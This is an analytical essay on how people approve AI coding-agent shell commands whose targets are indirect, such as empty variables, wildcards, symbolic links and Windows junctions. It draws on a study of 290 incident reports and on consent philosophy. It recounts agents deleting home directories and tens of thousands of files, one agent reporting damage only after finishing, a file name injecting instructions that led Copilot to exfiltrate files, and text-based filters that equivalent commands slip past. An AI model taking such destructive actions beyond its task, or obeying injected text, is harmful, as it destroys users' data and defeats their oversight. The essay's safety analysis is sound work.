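# Indirect targets in AI agent commands, and how to approve what you cannot see

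## What a person is asked when an agent wants to run a command

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, which are programs that let it read and edit files, search the web or run commands on a computer. Coding agents are the most common kind, and products such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor have millions of users. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which an agent performs hundreds of file operations and commands on a user's own machine, with all of the user's privileges. Such an agent can delete the user's documents or stop their programs, so most of these products ask for permission before some actions.

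The person then usually sees a command, which often doesn't name the thing it will act on. It may use a variable, a wildcard or the output of another command in place of a file name. A target named this way is an indirect referent, and which file or program it refers to depends on the state of the computer. The resolved target is the specific thing it refers to at a given moment. A person can therefore understand every part of a command that deletes files and still not know which files it will delete.

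### From the model's output to a running command

The model only produces text. A second program, the harness, runs the tools and passes the results back. In the words of Anthropic's glossary, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." To use a tool, the model produces a tool call, which is structured output that names the tool and supplies its input. The most important tool for this subject is the shell, a program (such as the widely used Bash) that reads commands as text and starts other programs in response. A harness implements its own file-editing tool, so it can check each path the tool is asked to edit. It does not implement the programs that a shell command starts, as Zhong and colleagues point out, so it has to check a shell command mostly by its text.

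Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a guide for developers, gives an example in which a user asks for a list of the Python files in the current directory. The model replies with a shell tool call with the input `ls *.py`. The developer's application runs the command and returns the output, `analysis.py` and `process_data.py`, and the model either answers the user or requests another command. Even in this harmless case, the tool call contains no file names. The asterisk stands for any run of characters, and the two names first appear in the output.

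Before a tool call runs, the harness determines whether someone has to approve it. Claude Code first checks the command against rules that the user or their organisation has written, starting with rules that forbid commands, then rules that require asking the user, then rules that allow commands. Some read-only commands, such as `ls`, normally run without approval. For the rest, the session's permission mode determines who reviews the command, if anyone. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the harness asks the user before running most shell commands in Manual mode; in auto mode, now the built-in default for interactive sessions, a second model reviews actions in the user's place.

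If the harness does ask, it shows an approval prompt, a dialog that presents the proposed action. According to Anthropic's guide to handling these requests, execution stays paused until there is an answer, however long that takes. If the person refuses, the model receives the refusal and any reason given, and may try something else. If the person approves, the tool runs with the input the model requested, unless the application has changed it. An approved command therefore normally runs as the model wrote it, and the shell resolves any indirect names while running it.

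### What the prompt contains

Anthropic's documentation on permissions shows a prompt from Manual mode. The prompt is titled "Bash command" and contains a description, "Run the test suite", the command itself, `npm test`, and a line stating that the command requires approval. The user picks one of four answers. They can allow this single run, or allow it and save a rule, `npm test *`, that lets matching commands run without a prompt in future. They can also allow it and switch the whole session to auto mode, or refuse.

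Reviewers have reason to be somewhat suspicious of the description, because the model writes both it and the command. In the example tool call in Anthropic's reference for hooks (scripts that can inspect a call before it runs), the two are fields of the same input. "Run the test suite" is the model's own account of what it is about to do, and no program has checked that account against the files on disk. The description still tells the reviewer what the command is meant to achieve, but a model that is wrong about the value of a variable will most likely write a description with the same error.

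Saving a rule permits much more than allowing a single run, because the rule goes into the project's settings and covers future sessions anywhere in that repository. It matches the text of a command, with an asterisk standing for whatever follows. `npm test` runs whatever script the project's configuration file currently lists under "test", so a saved rule for it also covers scripts written later.

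Zhong and colleagues, who analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, conclude that approval prompts show commands rather than their effects on the file system. They name uninformative prompts as a cause in 31 of the reports. In one example, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises any code in the script. In another, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, and the prompt displayed a dense one-line script with an existence check, an error message, an in-place edit and a search. The script's only effect was to change "hello" to "replaced" in that file. A command's length or apparent complexity is therefore a poor guide to its danger.

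### Two commands that can each do two things

The first running example is a clean-up command:

`rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*`

`rm` deletes files, and `-rf` makes it delete folders and their contents too, without asking for confirmation. `$BUILD_DIR` is a variable, which the shell replaces with a stored value, and `/*` matches every non-hidden file and folder inside the folder it names. If the variable holds `/home/ana/shop/build`, the command deletes the build output in that folder. If the variable is empty, the command becomes `rm -rf /*`, which tries to delete files and folders across the whole file system.

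This has happened without an agent. In January 2015, users of the games service Steam found that its Linux start-up script could erase their files. GamingOnLinux's *Steam has a rather silly bug and it can remove your files* (2015) reproduces the line responsible, `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`, which the script ran without checking the folder first. A programmer had left the comment "Scary!" above it. bit-tech's *Steam for Linux hit by file-deletion bug* quotes a user who lost every file they owned on the machine, including the backups on a 3-terabyte external drive. File permissions stop an ordinary user from deleting the operating system's files but not their own documents, and the same is true of an agent running with that user's privileges.

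The variable can also be empty because the agent set it in an earlier command. Claude Code runs each shell command in a separate process, and Anthropic's tools reference warns that a variable exported in one command won't be available in the next. If the model sets `BUILD_DIR` in one tool call and runs `rm -rf $BUILD_DIR/*` in the next, the second call becomes `rm -rf /*` unless the user's own environment also defines the variable. With the shell tool that Anthropic offers to developers, the application keeps one Bash process alive, so variables survive from call to call. The same two calls would clear a build folder under one harness and try to delete everything on the disk under the other, and a reviewer can't tell from the calls which harness is running them.

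Claude Code has a guard for this form. Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)*, a software vendor's summary of the documentation, reports that `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` triggers a prompt even in the mode that skips nearly all others, because the variable might be empty. Users can switch that prompt off, according to Anthropic's page on permission modes. When it does appear, it doesn't help them much in deciding whether to approve the command, because the command looks the same whether the variable is set or empty.

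The second example is a command for freeing a port:

`kill $(lsof -ti :3000)`

A port is a number that directs network traffic to a particular program on a machine, and developers often run a website they are working on at port 3000. `kill` sends a running program, or process, a signal to stop. The shell runs the command inside `$( )` first and replaces it with its output. *Django* (Johnson, 2023) explains that `lsof` lists processes and the files they have open, and that operating systems treat network addresses as files; `-i` selects processes by address or port, and `-t` reduces the list to process numbers.

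`lsof` may list the browser as well as the server, because a browser displaying the site also has a connection open to port 3000. Johnson recommended a similar command and about six weeks later added `-sTCP:LISTEN`, which keeps only processes that are listening for connections, to avoid stopping the browser during a page load. The shorter form is still in circulation. ACM at Illinois' *Kill everything running on a certain port* gives it as a quick recipe, with administrator rights added. In a post on the Cursor editor's forum, *Why does Cursor keep opening connections on 3001?*, a user ran `lsof -i :3001` against a local development server. The output includes several lines for Firefox, process 95655, with established connections to the server's port. With `-t` added, Firefox would have appeared only as the number 95655, and `kill` would have acted on it along with the server.

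| Text the reviewer sees | State of the machine | What the command does |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*` | The variable holds the path of the build folder | Deletes old build output, which the next build recreates |
| `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*` | The variable is empty | Tries to delete every file on the machine, and succeeds with the user's own |
| `kill $(lsof -ti :3000)` | Only the development server is using the port | Tells the server to stop |
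| `kill $(lsof -ti :3000)` | A browser has a page from the server open | Tells the server and the browser to stop |

### Words, target, effect and intention

The words of a command are the characters in the tool call. Its target is whatever those words refer to when the command runs, such as particular files or a process. The effect is what happens to the target, or what the command reads or sends. The intention is what the user wanted when they set the task, which they may have stated loosely ("clean this up", "the port is stuck"). A command can go wrong between any two of these, and the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected include failures at each point.

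One agent tried to delete a file named `~` but deleted the user's home directory, because the shell interprets an unquoted tilde as that directory. The model had identified the right file but wrote a command that referred to something else. In other cases the agent acted on the right files but did the wrong thing to them, as when users asked an agent to archive files and it deleted them. The paper also describes running `cargo build`, which compiles a program, in a project with a malicious dependency. The build reads the user's private SSH key and alters their shell configuration. The command and the project it refers to are both clear in this case, so knowing the target would not have warned anyone. These reports come mostly from issue trackers, forums and social media, where people write about disasters and seldom about uneventful use, so they establish that such failures occur but provide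 little evidence of how often.

An error at this stage can be permanent. Claude Code takes snapshots of files before the model edits them, so that a user can rewind to an earlier version. But rewinding reverses a shell command's changes to a file only if the model had already used its editing tools on that file in the same conversation. It also cannot restart a process that `kill` has stopped. In 40% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether recovery was possible, the user could not fully recover what was lost.

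A reviewer at an approval prompt can see the text of the command. They normally also know what they intended, and the model's description tells them roughly how the model understood that intention. If the command is indirect, they have to guess its target and therefore its effect. What can a reviewer responsibly approve from the text alone? This matters in practice because people nearly always approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that people approve 97% of the time in Claude Code.

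A careful reviewer could leave the prompt open and check the target in another window. This works reasonably well for port 3000 because the port belongs to the whole machine, so running `lsof -i :3000` lists by name the processes using it at that moment. Checking `BUILD_DIR` this way can mislead, because the other window runs a separate shell with its own variables. Printing `$BUILD_DIR` there may show a sensible path even when the variable is empty or unset in the agent's shell.

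## How commands name their targets indirectly

The computer finds the target of every indirect name by looking it up in a particular source, such as the system's list of ports in use or the variables of one shell process. Knowing the target in advance requires reading that same source in the state it will have when the computer looks up the name.

### The order in which Bash fills in a command

Before Bash starts a program such as `rm`, it turns the command into a list of literal words, which become the program's arguments. The Bash manual calls the steps expansions and gives them a fixed order:

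1. Brace expansion turns `{old,new}.log` into `old.log new.log`.
2. Tilde expansion, variable expansion, arithmetic and command substitution happen in one pass, from left to right. `~` becomes the path of the user's home directory, `$BUILD_DIR` becomes the variable's value, and `$( )` becomes the output of the command inside it.
3. Word splitting cuts the results of step 2 into separate words at spaces, tabs and line breaks, except where they stand inside double quotes.
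4. Filename expansion replaces patterns containing `*`, `?` or square brackets with the names of the files that match.
5. Quote removal takes out the quotation marks that the earlier steps relied on.

Suppose the build folder contains two files, `app.js` and `index.html`. The clean-up command then develops like this:

| Stage | `BUILD_DIR` holds `/home/ana/shop/build` | `BUILD_DIR` is empty |
|---|---|---|
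| As written | `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*` | `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*` |
| After variable expansion | `rm -rf "/home/ana/shop/build"/*` | `rm -rf ""/*` |
| After word splitting | No change | No change |
| After filename expansion and quote removal | `rm -rf /home/ana/shop/build/app.js /home/ana/shop/build/index.html` | `rm -rf /bin /boot /etc /home` and so on |

`rm` receives only the words in the last row, not the variable or the asterisk. The usual Linux version of `rm` refuses to delete `/` itself by default, but that safeguard doesn't help here because the arguments are `/bin`, `/home` and the other top-level folders.

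The quotation marks in the command prevent word splitting, in which the shell breaks a path at its spaces. If the path were `/home/ana/my shop/build` and the command lacked quotes, `rm` would delete anything called `/home/ana/my`, along with whatever matched `shop/build/*` in the current directory. Quotes do not protect against an empty value, so a reviewer who checks only for quotes would miss that risk.

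The shell expands a tilde only when it is unquoted and at the start of a word. `rm -rf ~` therefore refers to the home directory, while `rm -rf '~'` and `rm -rf ./~` refer to an item named `~`. A program can create a folder with that name by treating a path like `~/output` as literal text. An agent then has a good reason to delete the folder, but if it leaves out the quotes, the command deletes everything in the user's home directory. The tilde case that Zhong and colleagues describe happened this way, and their list of reports includes a second, in which the agent had created the folder itself.

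A stray `~/` in a delete command can also wipe out a home directory. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's diagnosis after Claude Code had deleted most of a user's Mac, which identified the command `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` in the log. According to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, the user had asked for a clean-up of an old repository. Anyone who read the whole command could have caught the mistake without knowing anything about the state of the machine. The quotation establishes what ran, but not whether the user had approved it.

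### Three classes of indirect name

For a reviewer, these names differ mainly in how much work it takes to find the target beforehand. A program can resolve some names by reading existing state, such as the contents of a folder. Others can be resolved only by running something, because the target is the output of another command or because the instructions are in a file that can do almost anything. The rest can't be resolved until the command itself runs, because it creates or selects its own target.

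| Indirect name | What fixes the target | When | What one would have to read or run | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable | The shell process that runs the command | Just before the program starts | The value in that same process | Read |
| Wildcard | The contents of a folder | Just before the program starts, in Bash | A listing of the folder | Read |
| Relative path | The current directory of the process | When the program opens the path | The directory in which the harness will run the command | Read |
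| Symbolic link or junction | The path that the link contains | Each time a program follows it | The link, and every link inside a folder that the command works through | Read |
| Port or process name | The operating system's lists of connections and processes | When a tool queries them | The same lists | Read |
| Git branch, image tag or active cloud account | A record in a repository, registry or settings file | When the tool runs | That record, sometimes on a remote server | Read |
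| Command substitution | The output of the inner command | Just before the outer program starts | The inner command has to run | Run |
| Script or build command | Other files and the programs they start | During the run | The files, and often a trial run | Run |
| A step that relies on an earlier step | State that the earlier step creates | Partway through the command | Nothing available beforehand is enough | Open |

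### Names that a program can look up

By default, Bash replaces both unset and empty variables with nothing. The setting `set -u` makes it stop with an error at an unset variable instead, and writing the variable as `"${BUILD_DIR:?}"` makes it stop at an empty one as well. An unset or empty variable therefore can't turn `rm -rf "${BUILD_DIR:?}"/*` into `rm -rf /*`, and a reviewer can see that from the command's text alone.

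Valve's 2015 Steam script had no such check. It set `STEAMROOT` to the output of an inner command that changed into the script's own folder and printed that folder's path. If the script couldn't change into the folder, the inner command printed nothing, and a later deletion started from the top of the file system. Nobody could approve or refuse the deletion, because it was a line in a start-up script. The size of the losses is known only from users' posts, but anyone could check how the script failed, because it was a plain text file.

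A variable can also hold a valid path meant for another purpose. Press accounts say this caused the loss of a 700 GB home directory in August 2026. In *Bad news*, the developer Guillemot (2026) describes asking Claude Fable for a system that would give each agent temporary storage under `/tmp` and clear it later. Fable started an unrequested review of its own design, and a safety classifier moved the session down to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 noticed that a symbolic link inside `/tmp` could cause a deletion to reach data elsewhere. It wrote a delete script that was supposed to refuse anything outside `/tmp`, and tested it on the home directory.

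According to Guillemot, the script failed to refuse. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss to a "variable collision". 24 Канал's *Штучний інтелект Claude випадково знищив 700 гігабайтів даних на ПК розробника* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of that article, explains that the test correctly classed the home directory as a dangerous target, but the final clean-up used the same variable as the test. The fault is a broken guard in Guillemot's version and a reused variable name in the other, and both versions rest on the user's account. Guillemot doesn't mention whether an approval prompt appeared. If one did, it probably presented a test of a safety script, which most people wouldn't think to refuse.

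The main risk with wildcards is that different shells handle them differently. Bash expands a pattern before the program starts, skipping hidden files by default and leaving the pattern unchanged if no file matches. In PowerShell, the standard shell on Windows, the deletion command `Remove-Item` interprets the pattern itself, and by default it treats square brackets as a wildcard even inside quotes. Web projects often contain folders with names like `[id]`, so a path can be a pattern by accident. Zhong and colleagues list a report in which a Cursor agent ran `Remove-Item` with unescaped brackets and wiped an entire F: drive instead of a project folder deep inside it. The user suggested bracket expansion as a possible cause, but nobody seems to have reproduced the fault.

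A relative path leaves out its starting point. `rm -rf *` names no directory, so it deletes the contents of whatever directory the process is in. In one of the 290 reports, Claude Code's shell lost track of its directory after the user interrupted it. It then ran `rm -rf *` in the project's root folder when it should have been in the subfolder `Builds/Xcode`. In another report, the agent ran a deletion from the root of a repository instead of the build folder and destroyed the Git history, including more than 76 commits that existed nowhere else. Such a command looks the same in the right directory and the wrong one, so an approval prompt has to state the directory to be useful.

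The current directory can become the target by accident. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, describes a Codex agent that tried to remove a small temporary folder and apparently removed the contents of the whole workspace. The command passed through PowerShell and then a second shell before it reached `rmdir`. The user suspects that the folder's name was lost along the way, which would have left `.`, the current directory, as the target. The evidence is indirect, since it rests on the command running for about 14 seconds before timing out, a long time for a small folder.

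An absolute path is safer only if the agent understands it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* relays an August 2026 Reddit post by a user who had asked for a backup. The agent was using a Unix-style shell on Windows, where `/c/Users/` means `C:\Users\`. It apparently mistook the folder at that path for a backup it had put in the wrong place, and deleted the user's whole profile. The command gave the full path, but the agent was wrong about what the folder was, and a reviewer unused to the notation could easily have made the same mistake. This account, too, relies on the user's post.

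### Links, and the deletion of 48,000 files

A symbolic link is a small file that contains the path of another file or folder, and most programs treat the link as if it were its target. A Windows junction does the same for folders. Whether a deletion follows a link depends on the program and the form of the command. If `build` is a link to a folder, `rm -rf build` deletes only the link. With `rm -rf build/*`, however, Bash lists the contents of the linked folder, and `rm` deletes them. The clean-up example has this form, so it can empty a folder outside the project even when `BUILD_DIR` holds the expected value.

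In September 2026 a developer reported a much larger accident with junctions. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account. The developer had asked Claude Code to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a replacement that would first delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions. The new script left the junctions in place but deleted the contents of the folders they pointed to.

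The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions in 103 seconds. Of these, 7,332 were files in the old mirror, and the developer attributes the remaining 48,218, or 87%, to the live project. The deletion also reached the folder with the local Git history, and the developer admitted having no up-to-date remote copy. The agent reported the damage only after the script had finished.

Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss, and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* traces the story to a Reddit post that has since disappeared. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the same mechanism but drew on TechRadar, so it isn't separate evidence. Neither Antipov nor SC Media UK mentions an approval prompt. I would not put much weight on the exact count, but the mechanism is believable, partly because it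 had happened before. The reports that Zhong and colleagues collected up to March 2026 include one in which Claude Code followed junctions while removing copies of a project and permanently deleted the user's Windows profile folders.

Cloud storage placeholders are a less familiar kind of link. To save disk space, a service such as iCloud can keep a document's contents on its servers and leave only a placeholder under the document's name. In another of the 290 reports, Anthropic's Cowork agent had the right file names at every step, but it copied zero-byte placeholders and then deleted the originals, which destroyed 110 legal documents.

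### Processes, branches and accounts

Process names are less precise than ports. `pkill node` sends a stop signal to every process the user controls whose name contains "node". That includes the development server, any of the code editor's helper programs that run on Node, and possibly the agent's own harness. With `-f`, `pkill` searches the full command line of each process, so `pkill -f server` can match a text editor that has `server.js` open. The companion program `pgrep` accepts the same pattern and only prints the matches, so it is easy to list them first.

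Some names are designed to change what they refer to. A Git branch names a particular commit, and it advances whenever someone adds a commit to it. An image tag such as `shop:latest` refers to a packaged version of a program, and the publisher can move the tag to a new version at any time. `kubectl delete deployment web` removes a running application from whichever Kubernetes cluster (a group of servers) the user's settings currently mark as active, so the same command can act on a test cluster or on the one that serves customers. Line numbers in a proposed code edit can also end up referring to different code, because inserting a line shifts every line below it.

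Looking up a movable name doesn't always reveal what a command will destroy. `git reset --hard origin/main` moves the current branch to the commit that `origin/main` refers to and discards uncommitted changes to tracked files. Zhong and colleagues list a case in which Claude Code ran this command while several instances were working on the same project, and two days of uncommitted work disappeared. A reviewer could have looked up `origin/main` correctly and still missed the threat to the uncommitted work, because the command doesn't name that work.

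When `git commit` names no files, it records whatever is in the index, Git's list of the file versions that belong in the next commit. The blog post *Claude Code ate my repo* describes a user whose hooks added each edited file to the index and then committed. When the index went missing, the next hook created a new one containing a single file, and the commit after that recorded the other 875 files as deleted. A model wrote the commit message, "chore: remove archived logs and obsolete project files". The message matched the recorded changes, but it made the accident look like deliberate cleanup. The user had no decision to make because the hooks ran automatically.

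### Names that resolve only when something runs

In `kill $(lsof -ti :3000)`, the inner command might print the process numbers 4121 and 95655 on separate lines. Word splitting then turns them into two arguments, and the command becomes `kill 4121 95655`. If nothing is using the port, the output is empty and `kill` harmlessly exits with an error. An empty result in the clean-up command is disastrous because it leaves `/*`, which is itself a valid target.

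To find the target of a command substitution, a tool has to run the inner command. That is safe for `lsof`, which only reads. But the parentheses can contain any command, including a script, as in `rm $(./list-old-files.sh)`. To preview which files `rm` would delete, a tool would have to run that script before anyone had approved it. A tool can also mistake other text for a substitution. One report in the study concerns a permission checker that flagged ordinary quoted text because it contained backticks, an older notation for command substitution.

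The effects of a script or build command are defined entirely in another file. `make clean` runs whatever the project's Makefile lists under "clean", which may start further scripts. A reviewer can read the file if it is short and uses literal paths. A long chain of scripts is much harder to follow, and a reader can learn almost nothing from a compiled program. The `python3 setup.py` example in the study comes from such an attack. A file name containing instructions led GitHub Copilot to run a malicious script that sent system files to an attacker's server.

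The agent may also have written the dangerous file itself. In one report, Claude Code changed an audio generation script so that it deleted old samples automatically, and a later run destroyed 50 vocal recordings that the user had selected over seven sessions. The August and September accidents also involved deletion scripts that the agent had written shortly before. In all of these cases, an edit to a file introduced the deletion, and the command that then ran the file could look routine. A reviewer who approves the edit and the run separately has to remember the edit when judging the run.

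### Targets that stay open until execution

`git pull && make clean` downloads the latest version of a project and then runs the clean-up instructions in its Makefile. The download may replace the Makefile, so reading it beforehand may not show what will run. `curl <url> | sh` downloads a script and runs it immediately, and the server can send a different script each time.

The class depends on the whole command, so a name that is easy to look up in one command may be impossible to look up in another. In `BUILD_DIR=$(mktemp -d) && rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*`, the program `mktemp` creates a temporary folder with a random name, so the variable has no value to read until the first half has run. The `&&` makes Bash stop if `mktemp` fails. With a semicolon instead, Bash would continue with an empty variable and run `rm -rf /*`, as in the Steam accident.

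Other programs can also change the state, so a target that someone has looked up correctly may be different by the time the command runs. This is a separate problem from finding the target.

### What 290 public reports can establish

The study by Zhong and colleagues is the broadest collection of these accidents. It covers February 2024 to March 2026, a period that ends before the two large losses described above. Of its 290 reports, 205 are GitHub issues, 31 come from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blogs and 11 from the US government's database of software vulnerabilities. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). The study excludes duplicates and cases in which the user explicitly asked for the destructive action.

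The researchers sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits (demonstrated ways to attack an agent) and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. To label the causes, they first analysed 100 reports by hand and wrote definitions. An agent then labelled all 290, including the first 100 as a check, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions. The paper doesn't give how often the human and agent labels agreed, so small differences between its counts are not very reliable.

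Three of the counts bear directly on approval, and a report can have several causes:

| Cause | Reports | Share of the 290 |
|---|---|---|
| The user had switched on automatic approval | 80 | 28% |
| A filter judged the text of a command without regard to its effect | 52 | 18% |
| The approval prompt was uninformative | 31 | 11% |

Automatic approval appears more than twice as often as an uninformative prompt. Better previews would directly help only the smallest of these groups, since people who have turned prompts off wouldn't see them. Zhong and colleagues argue that the groups are connected, because frequent prompts that reveal little lead people to allow everything. That seems plausible, and some users describe turning protections off out of frustration, but the counts can't test it without including users who saw better prompts.

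The 31 reports also cover different problems. In one, a Codex prompt displayed only the first of several commands joined by `&&`, a display fault that could occur even with explicit targets. In another, a user repeatedly approved `rm -rf` on configuration files without reading the prompts, so a preview would have helped only if it had caught the user's attention. In a third, a user chose "allow always" while Gemini CLI was installing a package, and the agent later deleted the contents of their home directory.

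The 52 filter failures bear more directly on indirect names. A harness's filter usually checks a command before the shell expands it, so a rule against deleting `/home` will not match `"$BUILD_DIR"/*`, whatever the variable holds. The paper stresses two further problems. Many commands have the same effect, so a ban on `rm` does not block `unlink`, `find -delete` or Python's `os.remove`. One permitted command can also have many effects, depending on its arguments. Adding rules has not solved this. Codex has 120 default rules in about 4,700 lines of code and still appears among the failures. As an alternative, the paper proposes YoloFS, a file system that records effects directly.

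None of the study's categories counts indirect names separately. The tilde case falls under "incorrect tool use", which covers 27 reports and also includes badly quoted commands. A wrong directory or an unexpected junction could fall under several categories. We therefore can't determine from the study what share of accidents began with a name that the reviewer couldn't resolve.

The collection overrepresents disasters and damage that users notice. Users noticed the damage immediately in 83% of the reports where their awareness is known. Slow or silent damage is probably more common than the collection suggests. The number of reports per product also depends on how many people use it and whether it has a public issue tracker, so the 97 reports for Claude Code don't show that it is the most dangerous of the 13 products.

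Public complaints undercount the times an approval prompt worked, because users who refuse a command and carry on rarely file a bug report about it. The collection contains one such case, in which Copilot proposed deleting a whole folder after the user had asked it to move a file, and the permission prompt prevented the deletion. We can't tell from public complaints how many similar refusals went unreported.

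## Whether approving a description approves what it picks out

Suppose Ana approves `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*` to clear her build folder. The variable turns out to be empty, and the command deletes her documents. She approved the command, but did she approve the loss of her documents? One argument that she didn't goes like this:

1. An approval authorises only what the approver understood.
2. Ana understood a description, "everything in the folder that `BUILD_DIR` names".
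3. That description doesn't reveal which files it picks out.
4. Her approval therefore doesn't authorise deleting those files.

This seems right about the documents. But if the argument were sound, Ana's approval would also be void when the variable holds the correct path and she loses only old build output, because the description revealed no more in that case. People could then hardly ever approve an indirect command. At least one premise must be too strong, although a good deal of philosophy supports the first.

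### Why a different name can change what someone agreed to

In most sentences, it doesn't matter which of a thing's names we use. If process 95655 is Firefox, and process 95655 is using 400 MB of memory, then Firefox is using 400 MB of memory. Sentences about what people believe are an exception. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* uses the example of Lois Lane, who believes that Superman can fly. She doesn't know that Superman is her colleague Clark Kent, so it is natural to say that she doesn't believe Clark Kent can fly.

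Philosophers call such contexts referentially opaque. Quine's *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956) gives the standard example. Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously, and thinks the man is a spy. He has also once seen a grey-haired man at the beach, whom he considers a pillar of the community. Ralph doesn't know that both are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt. He believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy and doesn't believe that the man at the beach is one. Swapping the two descriptions makes both of these reports false.

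Quine extends the point to wishes, and separates two things that "I want a sloop" can mean. There may be a certain sloop that the speaker wants, or the speaker may simply want to own one, in which case any sloop will do. An approval can have the same two meanings:

| | A particular thing | Anything that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Quine's sloop | There is a sloop, and I want that one | I want to have some sloop or other |
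| Port 3000 | There is a process using port 3000, and Ana agrees to stop that one | Ana agrees to stop every process using port 3000, whatever it is |

Opacity alone doesn't settle the argument, because Quine also allows a looser sense of belief that ignores how a person describes the thing. In that sense, Ralph believes of Ortcutt both that he is a spy and that he isn't. We could talk about approval in the same way. If the browser were the only process using port 3000, Ana would, in the looser sense, have approved stopping her browser, even though she would have refused if the prompt had said "Firefox". We therefore need a reason to care about the stricter sense, in which the description matters.

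The philosopher Onora O'Neill, citing Quine, argues in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001) that consent is opaque. People consent to a proposal under some description, and their consent doesn't automatically extend to what the proposal implies, what it causes or its more specific details. In *Some limits of informed consent* (2003), she applies this to Alder Hey, a British hospital where some parents had consented to the removal of tissue but objected that they had never consented to the removal of organs. Although organs consist of tissue, O'Neill thinks the parents were right as a point of logic.

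For O'Neill, consent matters because it provides reasonable assurance that nobody is deceiving or coercing the person who gives it. If the parents could "consent" to organ removal without realising it, their consent would provide no such assurance. An approval prompt has a similar purpose, which is to let users stop actions they don't want. It can't do that if a yes also counts as approval of things the user had no way of recognising. This is a good reason to use the stricter sense, and it supports at least a weaker version of the first premise.

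Some writers don't tie consent to understanding this closely. *Advance research directives* describes an approach that treats consent as a speech act that changes what other people may do, and separates its validity from how much the person understood. On that approach, Ana's click may well be a valid approval, but we would still have to determine what it permits.

### A particular process, or whatever fits

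The second premise assumes that Ana understood only a description, but often she also has a particular target in mind. If she started a development server ten minutes ago and the agent proposes to stop whatever is on port 3000, she is probably thinking of that server.

Donnellan (1966), in *Reference and Definite Descriptions*, distinguishes two uses of a description. A speaker who uses it referentially has a particular thing in mind and uses the description to help the hearer pick it out, while a speaker who uses it attributively means whatever fits. One of Donnellan's examples is the order "Bring me the book on the table". If the speaker has a certain book in mind, and it is actually beside the table, the hearer can bring it and ask whether it is the right one. But suppose the speaker has just heard that someone put a book on an antique table, where nothing should be put. Then only a book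 on that table will do, and if there isn't one, nobody can carry out the order.

Ana could approve "stop whatever is on port 3000" in either way. If she means her server, she is using the port number only to identify it. Stopping the browser then goes beyond what she meant, and if the server has moved to port 3001, the command won't stop it. If she needs the port for another program, she means whatever is using it and may not care what that is.

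Even then, Ana hasn't approved stopping the browser. The browser fits the description in the command because it is connected to the port, but it doesn't fit the description she had in mind, because it isn't occupying the port.

"Delete all temporary files" is more clearly attributive, since hardly anyone has a list of temporary files in mind. It is unclear, though, which property makes a file temporary. Ana probably means files that nobody needs any more. An agent that runs `rm -rf /tmp/*` deletes files because of the folder they are in, which may contain the only copy of a report that another program saved an hour ago.

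Bash has nothing like the referential use. It acts on whatever matches the description, and it can't ask whether Ana meant the book beside the table. An agent can list the processes first and ask about a surprising one, but it has to notice that there is something to ask.

A program can't tell from `kill $(lsof -ti :3000)` whether Ana means a particular process or whatever process is using port 3000. Donnellan argues that this depends on what the speaker intends on that occasion, not on the sentence's grammar. The speaker's beliefs don't settle it either, since someone can be sure who fits a description and still mean whoever fits it. Approval makes the intended meaning harder to determine, because the model writes the description and Ana only agrees to it. The model may have used `$BUILD_DIR` for one folder while Ana took it to mean another.

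The second premise is therefore false whenever Ana has a particular target in mind. This doesn't help the agent if the command reaches something else, because approving one particular server is even less likely to cover a browser than approving whatever is using the port.

### Rules, risks and unknown details

People are right to approve rules without listing the cases they cover. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions routinely delegate authority by approving rules instead of individual actions. It proposes doing the same for agents with a "delegation envelope", a set of actions that an agent may take without asking.

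The philosopher Neil Manson makes the more general point that all consent is broad. In *The Scope of Consent*, he gives the example of a customer who asks for five red apples. The shopkeeper may bring any five red apples, but not green ones. People who donate samples to a biobank, a store of biological material for research, can likewise permit studies that nobody has planned yet. That doesn't allow anyone to sell their data or the police to use it. Manson calls such permission "open-but-bounded".

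Ordinary people seem to agree. *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs* reports an experiment in which roughly 220 people used a seven-point scale to rate the validity of a woman's consent to donate her eggs to research. The average rating was 6.49 when she had received specific information, 5.79 when the information was broad and 4.87 when she had received none. Participants accepted broad consent as valid, though less so than specific consent. Medical research differs from shell commands, so this is only weak evidence about approval prompts.

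The objection succeeds against the first premise as it stands. Ana can authorise the deletion of a file she has never heard of if it falls within limits she understood. This also explains why the empty variable is so dangerous. She thinks the limit is the build folder, but the command's limit is whatever the variable holds, so the limit changes without her knowing.

Ana might also accept the risk knowingly. If she is working on a disposable virtual machine, she may realise that the variable could be empty and approve the command anyway. Her approval then covers a bad outcome as well as a good one, but only if she knows roughly what she could lose. As O'Neill argues, someone who consents to a cause without knowing its effect hasn't consented to the effect. Knowing that agents sometimes make mistakes isn't the same as accepting that this command may delete every document on the disk.

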